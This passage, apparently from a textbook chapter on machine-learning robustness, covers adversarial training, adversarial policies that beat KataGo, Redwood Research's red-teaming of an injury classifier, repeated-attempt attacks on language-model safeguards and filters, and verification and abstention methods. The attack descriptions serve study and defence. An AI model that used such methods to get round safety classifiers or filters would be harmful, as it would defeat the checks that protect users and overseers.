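If ordinary training leaves the boundary too close to the data, developers can train for low robust risk instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: E [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

*Adversarial training* alternates between the adversary's problem, which is the inner maximum, and the developer's, which is the outer minimum. The program attacks the current network by altering a batch of training images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats with new attacks on the adjusted network.

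The simplest version uses the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training against it cut the maxout network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. By 2017 other researchers had found important shortcomings in one-step training. Mądry and colleagues used many small steps, each followed by a correction that returns the image to the allowed set. Their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, accuracy under attack was 46%.

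If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it. But the attack climbs from a starting point to a nearby peak of the loss, and a higher peak may lie elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of five images and found peaks of very similar height. They took this as evidence that other attacks that follow the slope of the loss would find nothing much worse, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Error under a known attack is therefore a lower limit on robust risk. Training lowers this limit, and sometimes the robust risk falls too, but sometimes the network only becomes harder for that attack to fool.

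Adversarial training is still one of the better defences for images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compared it with image compression, noise removal and no defence on three collections of images at four resolutions. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases. For one network that classified photographs of food at 64 by 64 pixels, it raised the root-mean-square change per input needed to fool the network on 90% of the images from about 0.9/255 to 4.5/255, which is still small.

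### Superhuman Go programs

Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones, should favour the defender. The rules settle who has won, so the specification is exact. An adversary can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program.

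KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo by playing only against a frozen copy of it. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. The first attack, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget, won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

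They trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Amateurs beat this attacker easily, so it was not a strong player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

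KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The old attacker stopped working, but it succeeded again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The second replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The table gives the success of an attacker trained against each defence.

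| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Every attacker in the table used some form of the ring trick. People who know the trick defend against all its forms about equally well, but the trained networks did not carry over what they had learned from one form to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength has little reason to explore such positions. They also found a different exploit, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. The attacker using it won 91% of games against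 the December 2023 version at 512 search steps.

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program produced by the nine rounds of training in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit, and noted that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the hope that excellent average performance brings robustness, because KataGo had that performance in a game played entirely against an opponent and could still be exploited.

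### Redwood Research and the injured characters

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a task in which only people could recognise a failure, whereas a computer can check who won a game of Go. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. An injury that got past the classifier stood in for a catastrophe, because the long-term aim was a system that avoids even a single catastrophic failure in use.

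The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets. Ziegler and colleagues then added examples from three rounds of attack:

- 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand to fool the classifier;
- 12,514 paraphrases of such snippets, which the language model GPT-3 produced;
- 4,904 snippets that contractors rewrote with a tool, which highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

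To measure progress, they timed how long contractors needed to find a new failure. Between the first classifier and the last, the average time about doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The last classifier's failures often involved indirect or ambiguous injuries, but researchers on the team could still construct more blatant failures using other tactics.

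Random tests showed no improvement. Of 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected a difference, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26% (at 95% confidence). The contractors' times gave a much clearer comparison, although they measure resistance only to those people using those tools.

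The low miss rate was largely due to a strict threshold, which led every version of the classifier to block about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage to the stories, because the generator could try another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues left open whether so many false alarms would be acceptable in other tasks.

### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

After many defences failed, theorists asked whether any classifier could resist adversarial inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data on high-dimensional spheres. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. On such data, most points are close to an error even when the error rate is low.

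Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), and it covers classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs. Treat an image with n inputs between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points farther than ε from it fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube. Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*.
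2. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to "cat". The rest of the cube is then such a set, so the points that lie deeper than ε inside the "cat" region fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube.
3. Suppose real cat images are spread out, so that their probability density is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform spread. At most U · e^(−πε²) of them can lie that deep.
4. The classifier gets every other cat image wrong already, or a change of length ε or less makes it answer something else.

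For U = 1 and ε = 1, at most 4.3% of cat images are safe, whatever the classifier's design or training. A change of length 1 averages 4.6/255 per input for an image with 3,072 inputs, and 0.4/255 for one with 480,000 inputs (400 by 400 pixels).

The third premise is the weak one. If real images of a class occupy only a tiny part of the cube, U is enormous and the bound tells us nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting a box around all the images in each class and writing its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. U is then at least e^(λn), and the theorem is informative only when π times the mean squared change per input exceeds λ. At λ = 0.80, the change must average half the full brightness range, which would ruin the picture. Successful attacks in the same experiments typically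 averaged between 0.1% and 1% of the range.

The estimates of λ are rough. The researchers generated at least 30,000 variants per class from a few hundred or a few thousand originals, and a box around 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions is probably too small. But human vision is also evidence against the premise. The theorem covers every way of dividing the cube into classes, including the way people do it. If, for every classifier, a change too small to see could alter the answer on most images, the same should be true for people, but people do not change their answer after a change they cannot see.

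Removing the proof of impossibility does not show that a robust classifier is achievable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a result by Pal and others that crowding is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since the classes must also lie far enough apart. Nobody can practically check that for real images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also cites work showing that robust training can need many more examples than ordinary training, and in some settings more computation.

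Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same images at different resolutions and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose, which is the direction the theorem predicted. For the most robust food classifier, the change needed to fool the network on 90% of images fell from 4.5/255 per input at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.9/255 at 400 by 400. The total length of the change grew from about 2.0 to 5.2, so attacks became easier only in the sense that the change to each input could be fainter. Forcing a particular wrong answer required only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong answer. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks is responsible. Zhao doubts that concentration of measure alone explains practical adversarial examples.

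### Language models and their safeguards

A user of a language model can type anything, so attacks are not limited to small changes to an ordinary input. The specification is also less exact than in Go, because someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues listed large language models, alongside image classifiers and Go programs, among the systems that "fail catastrophically" on adversarial inputs. Models have become far more capable since then, but the Go results are a reason not to infer robustness from capability.

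In measurements from 2026, every model in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* still sometimes failed on an unchanged prompt. Such failures matter more when an adversary can keep trying. Kaur's 299 prompts are enough for a tester to detect a 1% failure rate. At that rate, an adversary who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the rate is 0.01%, the adversary needs about 30,000 attempts for the same chance, which a program can make if nothing limits its access.

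Developers can put a separate filter around the model, as Redwood did with its story generator. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to one test prompt in 100, and the filter misses one harmful reply in 100. If the two kinds of failure were independent, one prompt in 10,000 would produce a harmful reply that gets past the filter. That figure applies at best to random prompts, because an adversary will search for prompts on which both layers fail together. A single such prompt makes the robust risk 100% for any adversary free to send it.

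Published failure rates for language models are therefore lower limits on robust risk, as they are for images. Kaur's point that the rate changes with the attack procedure matters most when the adversary can choose the procedure. Operators can watch for repeated attempts and change the system during an attack, a defence that a frozen copy of KataGo lacked. Tseng and colleagues suggest such defences for Go as well. A guarantee for such a defence would need a different threat model that limits how often the adversary may try and how much it can learn from each answer.

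## Proving a property for every input in a region

When an attack on a network fails, a better attack may still succeed. In verification, a program called a verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have, and tries to settle whether the region contains a *counterexample*, an input whose output lacks the property. If the verifier proves that there is none, the proof is a *certificate* for the whole region, including inputs that nobody has tried.

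*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves properties of this kind for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 small neural networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder and gives one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The researchers proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The proof covers every combination of the five numbers within stated limits, and δ is zero apart from errors in the verifier. It assumes that the sensors report the five numbers correctly.

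For an image classifier, the region usually contains all images that differ from a given image by at most ε in each pixel value, and the property is that the predicted label stays the same. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves this property. One minus the certified accuracy is an upper bound on the robust risk, apart from sampling error.

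### Why exact answers can take so long

Many networks apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each weighted sum z, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If the sign of every sum is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods for linear inequalities can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But each sum can be positive or negative, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs.

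Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, because one run of the network settles it. Finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic for which nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential time in the worst case. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Such a list can be translated into a network:

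1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true.
2. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). With inputs of 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network adds up these values for all clauses.
3. For each variable x, two more neurons supply the terms of x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The other output adds these up.

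An input that makes both outputs zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. An exact verifier that was always fast could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real verification problems are easier. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, keeps a trial value for every neuron and lets some values temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs them one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs keep failing. The original attempts to prove ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Four verifiers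 also solved all 100 of the competition's networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

### Interval bound propagation

A verifier can often avoid the exact calculation by enclosing the possible outputs in a range. *Interval bound propagation* does this one layer at a time:

1. Take the lowest and highest value of each input in the region.
2. For each weighted sum, find the highest possible total by combining the highest value of every input that has a positive weight with the lowest value of every input that has a negative weight. Do the reverse for the lowest total.
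3. Apply ReLU to both ends, so that the range [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].
4. Repeat for each layer, then check whether every value in the final ranges has the property.

This takes about as much work as running the network twice. Every output that the network can produce lies in the final range, but the range may also contain values that it cannot produce. Suppose that x1 and x2 each lie in [−0.1, 0.1], that two neurons both compute h = ReLU(x1 + x2), and that the output is the difference between them, h − h. The true output is always 0. The intervals develop as follows:

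x1 + x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.2]

h lies in [0, 0.2]

h − h lies in [0 − 0.2, 0.2 − 0] = [−0.2, 0.2]

The ranges do not record how neurons depend on each other, so the last step allows one neuron to be at 0.2 while the other is at 0, although both always have the same value. The output always stays below 0.1, but this method cannot prove it. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe a related method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never proves a false property but may fail to prove a true one. The same is true of this method.

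In a deep network, the excess width accumulates because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, so they trained networks to have tight bounds. Their method lowers an upper limit on the loss under any allowed change, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks it finds. The resulting networks had the best verified accuracy of the time on three standard small-image datasets.

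### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

Tighter methods keep track of how neurons depend on the inputs. A *linear relaxation* replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. If the incoming sum z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The lower line can be a · z for any slope a between 0 and 1. In the small example z = x1 + x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and a slope of 0.5 gives

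0.5z ≤ h ≤ 0.5z + 0.1

When the verifier subtracts one neuron from the other, the terms in z cancel and the output lies in [−0.1, 0.1], a range half as wide as before. If the lower line had a slope of 0 (h ≥ 0), nothing would cancel, and the range would be as wide as the one from intervals. Good verifiers therefore adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

The remaining width comes from not knowing the sign of z. *Branch-and-bound* removes it by splitting the problem into two cases. Where z is at least 0, h equals z, so the output is z − z = 0. Where z is at most 0, h and the output are both 0, so the verifier has proved the property. Splitting would not have been enough with plain intervals, because for z in [0, 0.2] they still give an output range of [−0.2, 0.2].

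In a larger network, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, creates a subproblem for each case and calculates new bounds for both. It discards a subproblem once the bounds prove the property there, and splits the others again. With enough time, this finds a counterexample or completes a proof for any ReLU network, but the number of subproblems can double with every ReLU it splits. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) analyses Reluplex as such a method.

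Memory also limits these methods. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report that standard implementations must fit all the weights and the coefficients of the lines on one graphics processor. They adapted two techniques that developers use to split the training of large models across several processors.

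### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a vote to turn any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one, without analysing the network's internal structure. To classify an image, the new *smoothed classifier* considers many copies of it, each with normally distributed random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and gives the label that the base classifier gives most often. A small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote.

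To make this exact, let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label on a noisy copy. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Suppose an adversary moves the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its inputs. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most vulnerable base classifier with a given p has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. For that classifier, the probability of the winning label falls to

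Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With two classes, the label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means that r must be below the *certified radius*

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The same formula is valid for more than two classes, though sometimes conservative, because it treats all the other labels as a single class. If only p is known about the base classifier, no larger radius can be guaranteed.

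The theorem itself involves no chance of error, but it needs p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. The certification program estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for p that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

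The estimate of p is the statistical part of the guarantee. Here δ is 0.1% for each image, so up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images would not be surprising. The i.i.d. assumption is doubtful for real-world data, but it is safe here because the computer draws the noise itself.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the probability of any other label could still be as high as about 7 in 100,000, by the same calculation as for a filter that passes every test. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Noisy images are a distribution shift for a network trained on clean ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images.

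They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Length of the allowed change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 inputs of such a photograph alters each input by about a third of a step.

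Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying one with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary who stays within the certified radius cannot reliably force a wrong label, but may be able to push the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains. If abstaining would cause serious problems, the operator would also need a certificate that the majority stays clear within that radius.

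### What verifiers achieved in 2025 and 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives all verifiers the same questions on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois that combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound, won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

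The 94% that α,β-CROWN settled does not show how often verification works in general, because the people who propose questions choose them to suit the competition. Some remove the easy ones, and most choose networks far smaller than those in commercial use. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these let the adversary change only one pixel. The two transformers that classify images have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and even with changes of only 1/255 per input, α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of their 200 properties. Another verifier reported proofs for all 200, but the proposers had removed images they could successfully attack, so these properties are a poor test of whether such proofs are correct.

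Certified accuracy gives a better picture of what a verified classifier can do. For one 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained networks with recent methods that make verification easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for the wider of the two designs, with at most 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images | Allowed change per input | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
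|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary accuracy is also lower than in networks trained without regard to robustness, which classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 2/255, the narrower design had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of images undecided, so at most 72.6% could be safe. The wider design had a lower certified accuracy, but up to 74.6% of images could be safe. The narrower network may therefore look more robust only because the verifier reached its time limit on more of the wider network's images.

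Verification also finds failures that attacks miss. One of the competition's benchmarks contains counterexamples placed where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A deliberately simple entry, which used a standard attack to search for counterexamples, found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties for three traffic-sign classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. The most accurate of the three classified 96% of German test signs correctly.

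Verifiers can give wrong answers. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the verifier NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Even a verifier without programming errors can be wrong if it reasons about exact real numbers, because the network uses rounded ones and may behave differently from what was proved for inputs very close to the boundary. A counterexample provides its own evidence, but accepting a claim that none exists currently depends mostly on trusting the verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

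### Certificates for text

A language benchmark in the 2026 competition uses two small classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. To define a region, the benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning by adding typing errors, changing words and paraphrasing, and drew the smallest box around all the resulting points. The property holds if every point in the box receives the right label. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

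This tracks meaning more closely than pixel distance does, but the box fits the phrases only loosely. A new paraphrase may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The classifiers have about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs do not cover the much larger language model that produces the 30 numbers.

Researchers are also trying to verify transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Attention, which combines information from different words, multiplies values that both depend on the input, so straight lines enclose it less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, introduced adjustable bounds and verified many cases that earlier methods could not. The advantage of these bounds over earlier ones grew with the depth of the network.

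None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe covers the replies of a large language model. The model's size is part of the difficulty, but users can also type anything, so the region can't be small, and there is no exact definition of a harmful reply to use as the property. Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size, but it needs inputs to which noise can be added and a short list of labels to vote on, and free text provides neither.

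### What the region leaves out

A certificate covers only the region around one image. Operators could run the verifier on every image they receive, but they would learn only whether the predicted label stays the same under small changes, not whether it is correct, because nobody has labelled the new image. The certified accuracy in the table is therefore an average over the distribution that supplied the test images, and distribution shift can lower it. The density-ratio inequality applies if every image without a correct certificate counts as a loss. For the narrower CIFAR-10 network this loss is 34%, so if some images become three times as common in use, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

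Pixel distance is also a poor measure of change in meaning. If a camera moves slightly and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, a person sees no difference. But pixels along a sharp edge between black and white change by the full range of brightness, far more than 8/255, so the shifted picture lies outside the region. A small change in pixels can also change the meaning. In a greyscale scan of an invoice, erasing a decimal point one pixel wide is a change of length 1.0 at most, and a classifier with a certificate for a larger radius would have to output the same amount with and without the point. A larger certified region is therefore an improvement only if the right answer is the same throughout it.

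Some researchers define the region by a change that people care about. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers slanted handwritten digits, and six verifiers settled all 72 of its questions. A learned model generates the digits, so a proof covers only the slants that this model can produce, and whether the digits resemble real handwriting has to be tested. Another benchmark covers movements of a camera in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

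ACAS Xu avoids most of these problems because its network has only five inputs, each measuring something that engineers understand. Engineers can describe a whole class of situations, such as "the intruder is far away", as limits on those inputs. An image classifier's inputs are brightness values, and no one knows how to write "every picture of a stop sign" as limits on them. Kohli and colleagues noted in 2019 that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and suggested that systems might learn specifications from people's feedback. A learned specification would itself need testing on situations the feedback did not cover.

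## Guarantees that test the new data or refuse to predict

Verification proves a property for a region defined in advance. When developers cannot define the situations a system will meet, they may still be able to collect examples of them. Suppose a spam filter built for an office is moved to a hospital, and its developers have labelled office mail and a batch of unlabelled hospital mail. The earlier impossibility proofs apply to this case, but they assume that the filter must label every message. In the example with points on a line, a filter that is allowed to decline can refuse every even point and make no errors, while still answering every point like those in its training data.

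Declining to answer, or *abstention*, is not enough by itself. A filter that decides what to refuse before it receives the new mail may still misclassify a rare message. A spammer who finds that message can send it repeatedly, but the copies form a conspicuous cluster when the mail is examined as a batch.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use a small example to show how refusal and unlabelled data work together. Suppose each message is a point on a line, and a message is spam if it falls in one unknown interval. If the training data include some spam, the learner is unsure only about the gaps between the outermost spam and the nearest legitimate messages. It can refuse to classify messages in those two gaps and make no errors. If all the training messages are legitimate, the spam interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. The learner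 can then refuse every gap that holds more than k new messages and mark everything else as legitimate. The spam interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

With 10,000 training messages, 10,000 new ones and k = 100, the error rate is at most 1%. At most 99 gaps can hold more than 100 new messages each. Even if these are the 99 gaps with the largest shares of ordinary mail, together they typically contain about 5.6% of it, so the filter still answers about 94% of messages like those in training.

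### Errors and refusals in "Beyond Perturbations"

Goldwasser and colleagues generalised this to other hypothesis classes. Let P again be the distribution in training and Q the distribution in use. They limit two quantities:

- the *error rate*, which is the probability that a message from Q gets an answer and the answer is wrong;
- the *refusal rate*, which is the probability that the filter refuses a message from P.

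A *PQ learner* is one that keeps the sum of the two below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P and Q. No learner can guarantee few refusals under Q, because all the new mail may be unlike anything in training. But the density ratio limits some of these refusals. If the learner refuses 1% of mail drawn from P, then refused messages that are at most 20 times as common in use as in training make up at most 20 × 1% = 20% of mail in use.

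The error rate is the share of all new mail, including refused mail, that the filter answers wrongly. If a filter refuses 90% of the new mail and has an error rate of 3%, up to 30% of the answers it gives may be wrong.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a filter h that makes no errors on the n training messages.
2. Search the hypothesis class for a rival filter that agrees with h on every training message but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only messages not yet refused.
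3. If there is such a rival, refuse every message on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and let h answer everything that remains.

The proof assumes that the correct rule is in the class (realizability). That rule agrees with h on the training messages, so if h were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the correct rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round refuses more than ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round refuses a training message, because h and its rivals agree on all of them. A generalisation bound then shows that the algorithm rarely refuses fresh messages from P either. In effect, Rejectron refuses the messages affected by the ambiguity described earlier.

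The strength of the guarantee depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals on a line, and one more than the number of inputs for linear classifiers. With n training messages and a batch of n, each rate is at most

√( 2d · log₂(2n) / n )

plus a small term for δ. For intervals and n = 10,000 this is 7.6%. For a linear filter with 1,000 inputs to reach 1%, it would take about 600 million labelled messages and a batch of the same size. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this cost is partly unavoidable. For some classes, the number of examples must grow in proportion to d/ε², whereas without shift it grows roughly as d/ε.

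The guarantee also holds against an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, and who may replace any number of messages in a genuine batch with anything. The changes don't have to be small, as they do in the threat models for images. The filter still errs on at most ε of the batch, and the genuine messages it refuses also make up at most ε of it. If ε is 7.6%, a batch of 10,000 may still contain up to 760 successful attacks.

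Rejectron needs the whole batch before it can decide what to refuse. When predictions are needed immediately, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using it afterwards, for example by running a detector of offensive images once a day and having people inspect the refused images. They also tested a variant, which uses no training labels, on a classifier of handwritten lower-case letters. In one test they filled the batch with copies of letters that the classifier got wrong, and in another they added capitals. The variant kept accuracy high and refused mostly the copied errors and the capitals.

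The method does not cover concept shift, and its guarantee weakens quickly without realizability. If the best rule has a risk of η under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals together stay below the order of √η. When the best rule has a risk of 1%, the combined rate of errors and refusals can therefore be something like 10%. Refusals can also fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They advise developers in such cases to collect more varied training data or not to use machine learning.

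### A test for the whole batch

Rejectron's search for a rival may take too long. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that the optimisation it relies on is NP-hard even for very simple classes. An earlier paper by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, had proposed a coarser decision, in which the learner accepts or refuses the batch as a whole. This is *TDS learning*, and it has two requirements, each of which may fail with probability at most δ:

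- if the learner accepts, its filter has a risk of at most ε in use;
- if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Testing whether the two distributions are the same would take far too much data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a proof that checking whether n yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed requires a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2), which is about 10^15 for 100 features. A TDS learner only has to detect differences that could matter for the rules in its class.

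One method compares *moments*, which are the averages of the inputs and of their products. If any moment of the batch differs noticeably from the same moment in the training data, the learner rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and labels each new message by the polynomial's sign.

This works if every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training inputs. The polynomials must bound the rule on every possible input, including those that never occurred in training. Their average squared gap depends only on the moments of the inputs, so if enough moments of the training and new inputs match, the gap is also small on the new inputs. The rule therefore stays close to both polynomials there, on average.

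Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning is efficient for several simple classes. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning to neural networks that output a number instead of a label. In the table, d is now the number of inputs, and the exponents leave out constants and smaller factors.

| Rules | Training inputs | Computing time |
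|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers with a boundary through the centre | Normal and similar distributions | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Other linear classifiers, if one is exactly right | Normal | d^(log 1/ε) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes-or-no inputs | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Regions with up to ℓ flat sides | Normal, or uniform yes-or-no inputs | d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
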